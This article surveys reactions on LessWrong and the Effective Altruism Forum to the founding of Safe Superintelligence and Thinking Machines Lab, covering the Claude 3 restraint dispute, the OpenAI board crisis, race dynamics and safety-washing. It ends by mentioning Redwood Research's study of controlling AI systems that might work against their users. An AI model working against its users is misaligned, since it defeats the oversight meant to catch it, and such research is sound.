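# How the rationalist and effective altruist communities reacted to Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

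## Background: OpenAI, Anthropic and Sutskever before June 2024

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab are AI companies whose founders had held senior posts at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024, announced SSI that June with two co-founders. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines in February 2025. Both companies drew comment on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where users had been arguing about the dangers of advanced AI since long before ChatGPT existed. Those users had already seen people worried about these dangers found OpenAI, and others leave it to found Anthropic, and had formed opinions about how both companies had turned out.

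### The two forums and their votes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, started LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss how to think more clearly. He already believed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, could destroy humanity unless someone first solved alignment. Alignment is the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. AI has since become LessWrong's main subject. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Effective Altruism Forum for a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them rank AI among the largest risks to the world. The two sites' readerships overlap, and writers often post the same essay on both. Readers include researchers at AI companies, staff of safety nonprofits, grantmakers, and many amateurs, who often use pseudonyms.

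These communities care who builds advanced AI because they worry about alignment. If only a few companies can build a superintelligence, and the work goes badly by default, then much depends on what the people in charge do when caution would mean losing money or a lead. A new company also adds to race dynamics, the pressure on every AI company to move faster and take more risk because rivals are advancing. So even a founder with excellent intentions can make things worse by starting a company. For some readers the question is also practical, because they are deciding where to work or what to fund.

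Comments on both sites carry two scores. Karma records how worthwhile readers find a comment, and the agreement score records whether they think it is right, so a well-argued comment can have high karma even if many readers disagree with it. Established users' votes count for more, so a score of eight may come from two or three people. An agreement vote applies to the whole comment, however many claims it contains. In November 2023, a LessWrong user who had put about half a dozen opinions on OpenAI into one comment received disagreement votes and asked which opinion people objected to, but the only reader who answered had not voted.

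A thread is also a poor substitute for a survey. The participants are self-selected, a few people write most of the words, and those with no strong view say nothing. A thread can show that somebody held a view and what reasons they gave, but it is weak evidence of how many others shared it.

### OpenAI and the people who left it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Worry about AI was part of the motive. Altman and Musk had both publicly warned that machines smarter than people might threaten humanity's existence. When Sutskever spoke at Stanford in April 2023, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023) introduced him as the head of research at OpenAI and an architect of the GPT models. The company's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits all of humanity.

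Effective altruists were involved in OpenAI early on. Holden Karnofsky sat on its board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He had also co-founded Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who founded Anthropic in 2021 with her brother Dario and other former OpenAI employees. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), and within two years Anthropic was raising billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon.

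Anthropic justified its existence by arguing that safety research needs access to the most capable systems, so somebody careful has to build them. In March 2023 it acknowledged that such safety-minded work could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. As reassurance, it pointed out that it had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

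### The Claude 3 dispute

That reassurance became harder to believe after Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 and advertised its largest version, Opus, as outperforming its peers on most common tests. In the announcement, Anthropic described being at the frontier as the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Several people on LessWrong said they had understood Anthropic to have promised something else.

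The most specific recollections came from two people who had talked with Dario Amodei. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly came away believing the company had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist well known on the site, described a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Gwern remembered the policy, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, release only second-best ones, and wait for a rival to move before catching up. Gwern said the first two Claude releases had fitted this pattern.

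Amodei's public remarks were looser. In one podcast he said that Anthropic should not race ahead or build models far bigger than other companies', but should work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. In another he said that Anthropic had not caused the big acceleration around the turn of 2023. A LessWrong user called aysja conceded that none of this ruled out pushing the frontier, but thought it strongly implied restraint and that Anthropic had gained staff and goodwill from the implication. She contrasted this with a leaked pitch to investors, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". If Anthropic was racing, she wrote, that was a reason to trust its other safety commitments less.

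LawrenceC, another user, replied that he thought people had misheard Anthropic, and that its actual statements were closer to a plan to keep up with the leading labs than a promise to stay behind them. He agreed that the misunderstanding had helped Anthropic among effective altruists. He also doubted that Claude 3 had advanced the frontier much, because Anthropic had compared Opus with the original GPT-4 from a year earlier, and a newer version of GPT-4 beat Opus on every test with results for both. After using Opus for a full day, he conceded that it did advance the frontier, at least slightly.

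Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, said he had never formed the impression Moskovitz described, either before joining or from the senior staff he talked to regularly. He had instead heard of a general intention to think carefully about releases. He wrote that a published document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had replaced that intention in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic may scale up only as fast as its safety measures allow. He thought the rumour had started as an honest miscommunication and become exaggerated as people repeated it. Another commenter, who had asked around, offered to bet against that explanation.

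Gwern and another commenter also argued over whether Amodei could have told everyone the truth. The commenter thought Amodei could not honestly promise investors an unbeatable lead and also promise Moskovitz that he would avoid any meaningful lead. Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can hold back its best model and still be too far ahead for newcomers to challenge. The commenter doubted that investors would pay billions for a promise never to sell the better product. Gwern replied that investors had put tens of billions into a startup, meaning OpenAI, that advised them to think of the money as a donation.

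Zvi Mowshowitz, who posts long commentaries on AI news to LessWrong under his first name, took a middle position within the week. In *On Claude 3.0*, Zvi (2024) put the largest model in a similar class to GPT-4. He remembered hearing many times that Anthropic would follow and not lead, but he could find no source for an explicit promise. He thought Anthropic might have kept to its exact words but had worked hard to create a false impression. He also recalled his dismay at the company's founding, because it added another AI lab, whatever it said about safety.

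On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter defended the release as strategic, arguing that Anthropic needs a serious place in the industry to make its safety practices standard, and that this requires products people want and some boasting about them. Another replied that boasting is enough to make competitors hurry, whatever the model can really do. A third concluded more harshly that "stacking an org full of EAs seems to make very little difference" to how it makes decisions.

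Nobody in these exchanges produced a written or public commitment. There is much better evidence that Amodei left some people expecting restraint. Moskovitz and Gwern each reported this from their own conversations, and in late 2025 a critic of Anthropic added a third name, Nishad Singh, an early investor and former executive of the crypto exchange FTX. Hubinger's testimony does little to undercut theirs, because a chief executive can easily tell investors one thing and staff another. In June 2024 a LessWrong user reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. Anthropic replied that it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art. The reply establishes Anthropic's position in 2024 but not what Amodei meant in 2022.

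Some readers thought the believers had always been naive. One wrote that a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars in investment could not keep such a promise for long, even if its leaders had meant it. Another proposed, as a general rule, that unless people can see how they would sue a lab for breaking a commitment, they should read it as a statement of what the lab expects to want to do, provided it does not turn out to be hard or costly.

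### Sutskever's last year at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led jointly by Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to work out how to align a superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, then have it do much of the work of aligning stronger systems.

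Four months later, on 17 November 2023, Sutskever and other directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, accusing him of not being consistently candid with the board. Almost the whole staff threatened to leave. By 20 November Sutskever had publicly said he regretted his part and had signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return, and within another two days Altman had his job back. Many people thought the fight was about safety, although the board did not mention safety in its statement. Anthropic also figured in the dispute, because before the vote Altman had tried to push out a director, Helen Toner, over a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Gwern brought this up in the Claude 3 thread because the paper had credited Anthropic with the restraint that people there were now disputing.

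Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AGI under its leaders, among whom he named Altman and Murati. Leike resigned within days, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", as the Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* recounted the following month. The two statements are hard to reconcile. In the same week as the resignations, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign lifelong promises not to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned, which is a possible reason not to take Sutskever's message at face value. Whether such terms shaped his wording is unknown.

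Mowshowitz discussed the departures with host Nathan Labenz in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*. He cited press reports that the Superalignment team had asked for only a fraction of its promised computing power and had repeatedly failed to get it. By then, OpenAI had dissolved the team and spread its members around the company. Mowshowitz concluded that, until Altman showed otherwise, people should treat OpenAI as an ordinary fast-moving startup that did not take the safety problem seriously.

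### What LessWrong users made of his ideas

Sutskever had published little about how he would align a superintelligence, so his admirers relied on interviews. The fullest attempt is *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, in which a LessWrong user transcribed and commented on about seven minutes of Sven Strohband's interview with Sutskever.

Sutskever described three problems. The first was alignment, which he compared to nuclear safety, where a reactor must not melt down even in an earthquake or if somebody drives a truck into it. The second was that people with their own interests would control AI systems. He hoped that a superintelligence, which would understand reality more deeply than people do, would help solve the problems its existence created. The third was natural selection. Even if people solved the first two problems, the world would keep changing, and he thought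 people might respond by becoming part AI, though he was not sure.

The transcriber liked the second part best, reading it to mean that Sutskever wanted control only in the sense of preventing a meltdown, and beyond that wanted people and AI systems to work out goals together. The transcriber contrasted this with OpenAI's official plan, most of which predated Sutskever's arrival on the team. The transcriber thought that plan had little chance of working on systems that improve themselves, where alignment matters most, and that Sutskever understood this and was revising it. The transcriber also gathered from Sutskever's interviews that superintelligent systems should come to regard people somewhat as parents regard their children.

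Nothing in the transcript explains how to give a system a parent's attitude, or how to check that it has one. There is also little sign that these ideas had a following. On 18 November 2023, the day after the board dismissed Altman, two comments in LessWrong's thread on the news linked to the transcript, and they stood at 8 and 4 points. The transcriber had also written the comment that drew the disagreement votes, which claimed, among other things, that Sutskever was one of the best people to lead a safety project. By then even this supporter had doubts, writing that the attempt to remove Altman looked mostly like Sutskever's doing and that its manner had been "too erratic" for someone in charge of safety.

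Mowshowitz thought nearly as highly of Sutskever but much less of his ideas. On the podcast in May 2024, he said that Sutskever cared deeply about the problem and understood its stakes, but that his thinking about it was often fuzzy and nothing he had said in public was close to what would work. Mowshowitz expected Leike's approach to fail too, though he found it better grounded. He had had faith in the pair because Sutskever was known for trying a thing as many ways as it takes and discarding whatever he thought he knew. Mowshowitz had expected that, with enough computing power and four years, they would at least discover that their first plans did not work and could then try others.

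## June 2024: the response to Safe Superintelligence's founding announcement

On 19 June 2024, about a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced SSI on a plain web page of a couple of hundred words. The company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". His co-founders were Daniel Gross, an investor who had been an AI executive at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They described SSI as a "straight-shot" lab, meaning that they would sell nothing until they had built superintelligence. Readers argued mostly about two promises on the page. The founders wrote that they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and that their business model would leave safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

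Sutskever told Bloomberg that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* explained that "trust and safety" is what internet companies call their content moderation teams. At the most basic level, Sutskever said, the system should not harm humanity on a large scale. After that, he would like it to be a force for good, working from values such as liberty and democracy. He did not say how he would achieve either. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, pointed out that the founders had also not explained how they would pay their bills and earn investors a return, or whether SSI would cap its profits as OpenAI did.

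The LessWrong user harfe reposted the full announcement the same day in *Ilya Sutskever created a new AGI startup* (2024), adding that this was not an endorsement. The post received about three dozen comments. A link on the Effective Altruism Forum reached a score of 26 and received six comments. Mowshowitz opened that week's issue of his newsletter, *AI #69* (2024), with the news. Most of the responses in these places were critical, and many were jokes.

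### What "safe" and "ahead" could mean

One LessWrong commenter thought that anybody who promises to keep safety ahead should have to say how they would measure it, and gave two examples of what the promise might mean. A company might do the minimum that makes its product tolerable to society. Or it might recognise how hard it is to align a superintelligence, and invest enough that independent experts agree it has a 90% chance of solving the problem before it builds something dangerous. Both companies could truthfully say that safety was ahead by their own standard, though the first might have done nothing about superintelligence. The second standard is much stricter, but it still allows a one in ten chance of failure and relies on experts being able to estimate the odds of solving a problem that nobody had solved.

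One commenter took the founders to mean "try to be less unsafe than OpenAI while beating those bastards to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Another asked when safety had ever been ahead of capabilities, and reasoned that a company would first have to stop advancing capabilities while it made progress on safety.

Yudkowsky replied to SSI on Twitter, in a message that Mowshowitz reprinted, asking to hear any alignment plan that he could not "shoot down in 120 seconds". Yudkowsky is so pessimistic that few plans would pass that test, but SSI had not offered one to assess. Mowshowitz had a similar complaint. He thought it was good that Sutskever had nuclear safety in mind, but that this was "far from a complete answer". The founders had said that they would treat safety as an engineering problem, which describes the kind of work they expect to do but gives no reason to think it will succeed.

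GZERO Media objected to the nuclear comparison, asking whether a system would still be safe if it perpetuated racial bias, made things up or deceived its users. Commenters in the two forum threads did not discuss that objection. They already believed that the main danger was catastrophe, so they did not dispute Sutskever's definition of safety and wanted to know how he would meet it.

A LessWrong commenter did not trust Sutskever, or any other individual, to be the final judge of whether a design was safe, especially if that person was building the system. The commenter wanted a panel of independent technical experts to review a plan, and wanted most of the plan in place before anyone built the dangerous part. Anthropic had at least published its Responsible Scaling Policy, while SSI announced nothing comparable. A panel would not settle what it means for safety to stay "ahead" of capabilities,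 but it would take the decision away from the people who would benefit most from a lenient judgment.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one comment consisted of the words "Beware safety washing" and a quotation from *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023), which modelled the term on greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating how much a company does for the environment. In the quoted passage, Vaintrob warns that being safe with AI is hard and may be costly, so a company working on capabilities has a reason to overstate its focus on safety. The commenter did not say how this applied to SSI, and it applies only in part. The tactics Vaintrob listed include choosing a convenient idea of safety and conflating safety with other good qualities of a product. Sutskever had done neither, since he had chosen about the most demanding meaning of safety available and explicitly ruled out the easier one.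 But he had put the word "safe" into the name of a company that had not yet done anything. Mowshowitz granted that having no products was an improvement on other labs, but did not think the name was an improvement. With no record to compare the name against, nobody could show in June 2024 that SSI was overstating anything.

### The hopeful reading, and whether Sutskever could be trusted with it

The most generous comment on LessWrong described a high-integrity version of the plan that would be net good. SSI would accept plenty of capital, observe that safety was not clearly ahead, and then work entirely on alignment for years, unless and until somebody solved it. This is a fair reading of the announcement, because if capabilities may advance "as fast as possible" only while safety is ahead, they may not advance at all while it is behind. The commenter did not expect SSI to do this, and noted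 that it would not stop other companies from releasing something catastrophic. But the commenter said Sutskever had been fairly high-integrity as far as they knew, and that it would be "genuinely lovely" to see a lot of venture capital go into alignment.

Nothing in the announcement obliged the founders to behave this way. They would have had to tell investors, perhaps for years, that their money was funding research that would lead to a product only if it worked. So the hopeful scenario depends heavily on Sutskever's character, and several people thought his last year at OpenAI had already provided evidence about that.

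One commenter, replying to the comment about the final arbiter, wrote that running such a project safely would take a lot of moral integrity and courage, and that from the outside, the board's attempt to remove Altman made it look as though Sutskever had disqualified himself. The commenter was tentative about this, did not know Sutskever, and allowed that he might "mean well" at the moment. The commenter also hoped he would keep contributing to alignment research.

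A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued more specifically that Sutskever had played a large part in legitimising Altman's return, and that the board's resolve would have been much stronger without his change of heart. Sutskever was now promising not to bend to commercial pressure, the commenter wrote, when "in some sense" he had literally done so. Someone replied that they agreed with the spirit of the complaint but that, going by public documents, the pressure had been more societal than commercial. The two are hard to separate here, because employees who threatened to quit were loyal to colleagues and also owned shares in the company. But if the reply is right, SSI's promise is less reassuring. Having no products somewhat protects a company from customers and quarterly targets, but gives it no special protection against its own staff. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff turned against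 the board before Sutskever reversed himself.

Another LessWrong commenter questioned Sutskever's candour, citing the board's charge that Altman had not been candid and Sutskever's own farewell message, which expressed confidence in OpenAI. The commenter asked why his next project was an OpenAI competitor, and why anyone should believe what he said about his new company's principles in June if he had not been candid with the public in May. The message did mention a coming project that was "very personally meaningful", so he had not hidden that he was leaving to do something else. Politeness or the exit agreements that Hetzner described as gag orders might explain the rest of the message. Neither explanation answers the second question, because the new announcement was also a public statement by someone with reasons to sound confident.

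Another commenter tried to reconcile the two statements. OpenAI was explicitly pursuing AGI and SSI was pursuing superintelligence, so perhaps Sutskever expected each company to reach its own goal. This explanation is strained because, as the commenter noted, many people in the field expected superintelligence to follow very soon after AGI, once AI systems could do the work of software engineers. SSI would then have to overtake a rival that was already using those systems. The commenter also suspected that it might all be PR that nobody should take too literally.

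An Effective Altruism Forum commenter, who disclosed having received an AI-related grant of about $10,000 from Gross in 2019, also found Gross's thinking on AI safety "at best unclear". Gross had written an article called "The Climate Justice of AI Safety" a year earlier and had discussed the subject once or twice on a technology podcast. He was best known as an investor, including in the fund of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former colleague of Sutskever's who had just published a series of essays arguing that AGI could well arrive by 2027. The commenter wanted both Gross and Levy to clarify their positions and explain what they meant by commercial pressure. The commenter asked whether they objected only to short-term pressure and intended to profit immensely from AGI, which would be compatible with the announcement's wording. Gross left the company a year later, according to SSI's *Updates*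 (2025), but the question about profit applies equally to the company's investors.

Unlike those who doubted Sutskever's motives, Mowshowitz wrote that he sincerely believed Sutskever had "the best of intentions", but that he had become the latest person to do "The Worst Possible Thing", which was to found a new AI company explicitly trying to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz was deeply disappointed but not mad, since being mad did not seem helpful. A month earlier he had put some hope in Sutskever's habit of trying everything and throwing out what failed, and a company with rich backers and no product deadlines might seem to suit that habit. But Mowshowitz objected to the company's purpose. Despite Sutskever's good intentions, one more group was now trying to build the thing Mowshowitz was afraid of, and by his account its founder did not yet know what a safe version would look like.

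### Would having no products slow the race?

The best argument in SSI's favour concerned its decision to sell nothing before superintelligence, rather than anybody's character. A LessWrong commenter who took no position on whether the company was good overall liked the decision because products feed race dynamics. While typing, the commenter was notified that Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and wished every other lab had SSI's policy. The commenter thought the policy might also give SSI cover to study safety problems specific to superintelligence, while other labs worked on what they called shallow control of a language model's output.

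In a separate LessWrong discussion about openly released models, a user gave an example with two invented developers to show how one release can prompt another. Alice has the best open model and would prefer AI progress to slow down, but she also wants to stay ahead, for prestige or market share. If Bob releases a great open model, she has a reason to release her next one sooner, which she wouldn't have if he kept his private. Products also attract money to the whole field. After ChatGPT's release, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that it had drawn billions into capabilities research from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI.

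One person countered that other labs might become more paranoid that SSI was ahead of them, but thought the original argument was probably more correct. For 2024 that seems right. SSI then had three founders, a website and no known computing power, while rivals had releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to worry about. The counterpoint would become stronger over time, because years of silence from a well-funded company could mean that it has failed or that it is nearly finished, and a rival that respects Sutskever's ability may not want to assume it has failed. The founders had also said publicly that superintelligence was "within reach", which gives competitors a reason for alarm but no way to check whether it is justified.

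Research on races does not settle the matter. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on competition between states, cites a long-standing literature in which competition leads to greater risk-taking, but adds that nobody had adequately studied the conditions that make the effect stronger or weaker. Secrecy could also hinder cooperation. The philosopher Susan Schneider told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, that cooperation on AI was very important and that she expected the problem to be countries or corporations with a stake in secrecy. A lab that revealed nothing about its progress would be harder to include in any agreement between labs to slow down.

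The commenter who praised the policy still thought that, to limit the harm SSI could do, the company should state clearly that it would not publish its insights about capabilities, and should have security good enough to stop nation-states from stealing them. This secrecy is in some tension with the call for independent experts to review the plan, although reviewers could agree to confidentiality.

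How much those two conditions matter depends on how SSI expected to reach superintelligence first. A LessWrong commenter inferred that the founders must believe they could get there before Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while doing more about safety, with fewer resources, a smaller team and a later start. "How does that make any sense?" the commenter asked. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone wondered how SSI would get large numbers of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while avoiding commercial pressure.

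Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence*, a newsletter piece published the same day, offered a possible answer based on the company's finances. Altman had put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million, and Amodei expected models costing $1 billion that year and $10 billion the next. A standard estimate for the computing cluster needed to reach AGI was $100 billion or more. SSI had no revenue, so all its money would have to come from investors, and the piece doubted that anyone could raise $100 billion without a product plan. Its most likely explanation was that Sutskever thought he could build AGI for around $10 billion by finding much better algorithms, and then superintelligence for not much more. The piece also considered funding from a government or a technology giant, but judged this less likely because Sutskever would not want to cede control.

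This is a guess about what Sutskever believed, but it would explain why a small, late entrant thought it had a chance. It also weakens the case that SSI would calm the race. As Transformer noted, if the bet is sound, superintelligence could arrive much sooner than almost anyone thought. Any lab that learned of the better algorithms could run them on far more hardware than SSI had. The benefit of releasing no products would then have to be weighed against the damage from a single leak or one researcher moving to a competitor.

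People on LessWrong also guessed who would fund the company, suggesting Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and investors with ties to Israel's technology industry. But they noted that Thiel had expressed disbelief about AI doom and that Musk was said not to back companies he could not micromanage. Gross said raising capital would not be one of the company's problems. Mowshowitz thought it highly plausible that this team could do without a product, and by September the company had raised $1 billion, mostly from venture capital firms.

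### The repeating pattern

The first commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who said they were not part of this scene, asked whether this was "a disturbing pattern". In the pattern they described, a disgruntled engineer leaves an AI organisation and starts another that claims to care more about safety. Then the market, greed and power take over, and the result is one more competitor in a high-stakes race. On LessWrong, someone posted the passage from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* in which a falling bowl of petunias thinks "Oh no, not again". Yudkowsky told SSI that previous "packs of disaster monkeys" had said almost exactly the same things.

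Mowshowitz reprinted a joke by a Twitter user called Theo about new labs started by people from OpenAI. In 2021, a group of OpenAI employees worry that the company is not focused enough on safe AGI and leave to start their own lab. In 2023, an OpenAI co-founder has the same worry and starts his own. In 2024, Sutskever announces a new company. Theo did not name the first group or the co-founder, but they must be Anthropic's founders and Musk, who started xAI.

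No one else who described the pattern in these discussions named Anthropic either. Readers who had followed the Claude 3 dispute three months earlier would hardly have needed the name. Only two LessWrong comments mentioned Anthropic or its models, and neither was describing the pattern. One listed the company among the rivals SSI would have to beat, and the other cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example of a product release. A post elsewhere on the Effective Altruism Forum, about how AI labs shift under competitive pressure, did name Anthropic. It said that OpenAI had set up a company and partnered with Microsoft, and that Anthropic had pitched investors on a model ten times more capable.

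SSI fitted the first half of the pattern from its launch, as a new competitor whose founder had come from an existing lab and stressed safety. It was less clear whether Sutskever had left OpenAI for the same reason as Anthropic's founders. Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked with him on a landmark image-recognition system in 2012, said that people like Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and people like Altman had not. Sutskever had said only that he was confident in OpenAI.

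The second half, in which the market takes over, was a prediction. SSI's plan does rule out one way it could come true. Anthropic's critics were angry about the launch of a frontier model, and a company that launches nothing cannot repeat that. But OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, because it needed money for computing power, or in Altman's words "to pay the bills". Having no products would not have spared it that decision. OpenAI also capped its investors' returns and left a nonprofit board in control, whereas SSI had investors from the start and had disclosed no such safeguards.

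There is also a problem with how people picked the examples. One LessWrong commenter called SSI's approach the "galaxy-brained plan of literally every single AI safety company of note", then wondered whether only the companies that focus on capabilities become noteworthy. If so, the pattern looks more regular than it is, because nobody counts the cautious companies that drop out of sight. That is little reassurance about SSI, since a company that means to build the first superintelligence has to stay prominent.

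## From February 2025: the response to Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI about a year after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, saying she wanted to explore other opportunities. On 18 February 2025 she announced Thinking Machines Lab, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to investors. According to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, her co-founders were John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, all from OpenAI, and the team had about 30 people.

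On its website, Thinking Machines Lab complained that a few top laboratories held most of the knowledge about training advanced AI, and that people found the resulting systems hard to adapt to their needs and values. It planned to publish papers and code often, and to build systems that people could customise and work alongside, "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". But it also said it was building models at the frontier of capabilities in fields such as science and programming.

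The company made three promises about safety. It would keep "a high safety bar", which it explained as preventing misuse of its released models while leaving users as much freedom as possible. It would tell the rest of the industry what it learned about building safe systems. And it would speed up alignment research elsewhere by sharing code, datasets and model specs, which are documents describing how a model should behave. It expected methods developed for current systems, such as attacking a model to find its faults, to remain useful for more capable ones.

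The first promise is close to the "trust and safety" that Sutskever had said he did not mean by "safe." But the promises as a whole are easier to check than SSI's pledge to keep safety ahead of capabilities, because outsiders can see whether a company has released a dataset. They are still only plans, though, and warrant the same caution a LessWrong user had urged about labs' commitments during the Claude 3 dispute.

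### Mowshowitz's reaction

LessWrong users do not seem to have started a thread about the founding. Searches of the site for the company's name, "Murati", "Schulman" and "Tinker" (a product the company launched later that year) turn up none, though there could still be one under another title or on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Mowshowitz did respond, in a few paragraphs of that week's issue of his newsletter. He liked that the list of things to share with outside researchers, part of the company's safety promises, did not include model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. He thought the company might therefore be in a "sweet spot" where it shared only what did more good than harm.

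His main doubt was whether the company could stick to its purpose. He approved of top researchers working on collaboration and on what he calls mundane utility, the everyday usefulness of AI. But the founders had also called model intelligence the cornerstone of their work, and he thought they understood how much depended on it and that it was the path to AGI and superintelligence. He worried that a focus on products and collaboration "risks being overtaken by events", and thought it would be hard, though not impossible, to combine with building frontier models. He did not say which events, but presumably he meant that if AI systems come to do most work better without a person, a company devoted to helping people work with them will have to change its plans or fall behind.

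He also linked to the company's job openings, with a warning. He wrote that working there was probably a good career move for many people, but that he was not endorsing it as good for the world, or even neutral, in terms of human extinction risk. Anyone considering it, he said, would need to find out more and decide for themselves. Some of his readers choose jobs based on how the work affects that risk, so for them the warning may have been the most useful part of the item.

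Commenters on the issue discussed other topics: whether a reasoning model could multiply 13-digit numbers, whether hard new benchmarks still helped anyone make policy, and how to stop the Trump administration from dismissing recently hired staff at the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute.

### Schulman's two moves

Schulman, one of the co-founders, had already drawn some notice on LessWrong when he left OpenAI, which he had also co-founded, for Anthropic in August 2024. Sodium (2024), in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, posted Schulman's statement to the site because nobody else had yet done so. Schulman wrote that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that at Anthropic he could do research alongside people deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. He said he was not leaving for lack of support, since OpenAI's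 leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", whereas Leike had said nearly the opposite when he resigned from OpenAI three months earlier.

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. In early February 2025 he confirmed that he had left, thanked his colleagues, and said only that he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup after brief stint* (Goldman, 2025) reported the move before Murati had announced her company's name. Sodium added the news to the old post and extended its title to cover the second move, but offered no interpretation.

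Schulman had joined Anthropic to work on alignment, then left for a company whose stated purpose was customisation. His statements do not establish that the move was a loss for alignment. He had also joined Anthropic to do technical work himself, which he could do at a small startup, and Thinking Machines had promised to help alignment researchers elsewhere, though his second statement did not mention alignment. The move fits poorly with the pattern of safety-minded departures that people had described when SSI launched, because Schulman left the company best known for stressing safety and had nothing but praise for the people there.

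### Why this reception was quieter

Thinking Machines drew much less discussion than SSI. SSI's announcement drew about three dozen comments on a single LessWrong post, and Mowshowitz led his newsletter with it. *Zvi’s POV*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with him from after the November 2024 US election, still had SSI first in its full title. He gave Thinking Machines a short item below that week's job listings.

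The reactions also differed in content. Mowshowitz had objected to SSI's whole purpose, and others had questioned Sutskever's character. Mowshowitz asked whether Thinking Machines' focus would last but did not object to its existence.

Nobody gave a reason for the difference, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that Murati did not say she was building superintelligence. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) contrasted her company with Anthropic and SSI, which it described as more single-mindedly dedicated to AI more powerful than humans. People who believe superintelligence could kill everyone are likely to pay more attention to a company that names it as its only product.

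The name probably mattered as well. Sutskever called his company "safe", which invited readers to ask how he would make it safe, and many did. Murati's safety promises were one item on a longer page, and they were modest enough that few people would think of accusing her of safety-washing.

Murati was also less closely associated with alignment than Sutskever, who had jointly led the Superalignment team. Some LessWrong users had hoped for a lot from him or felt let down by him, and his vote against Altman had added to his reputation as someone who might act on his fears. That last difference between the founders later shrank because of testimony that readers did not have in February 2025. In *AI #141*, from late 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that Sutskever's testimony had confirmed that he and Murati both saw the fight as mainly about Altman's dishonesty and management style, and that attempts to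 blame AI safety or effective altruism were almost entirely scapegoating. This explanation also works less well for the company as a whole than for Murati, since Schulman had just spent months at Anthropic to work on alignment.

Timing may explain some of the rest. The press had been writing about "Murati's startup" before it had a public name, so the announcement was less of a surprise. It also came in the same week as Grok 3, a new model from Musk's xAI, and the threatened dismissals, which Mowshowitz treated as an emergency and asked his readers to help prevent.

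None of these explanations requires that anyone thought Thinking Machines was safer than SSI. By some of the standards people had applied in June 2024, it was worse. The LessWrong commenter who praised SSI for releasing no products had also wanted it to keep its capabilities insights secret, while Thinking Machines intended to sell products, publish often and build frontier models. A reader who cared mainly about race dynamics had more to object to in Murati's plan than in Sutskever's.

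### What safety researchers made of Tinker

The company's first product got more substantial discussion. Tinker, announced in the autumn of 2025, is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its behavior. A week after the announcement, Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when they might be working against their users, published *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* and also posted it to LessWrong.

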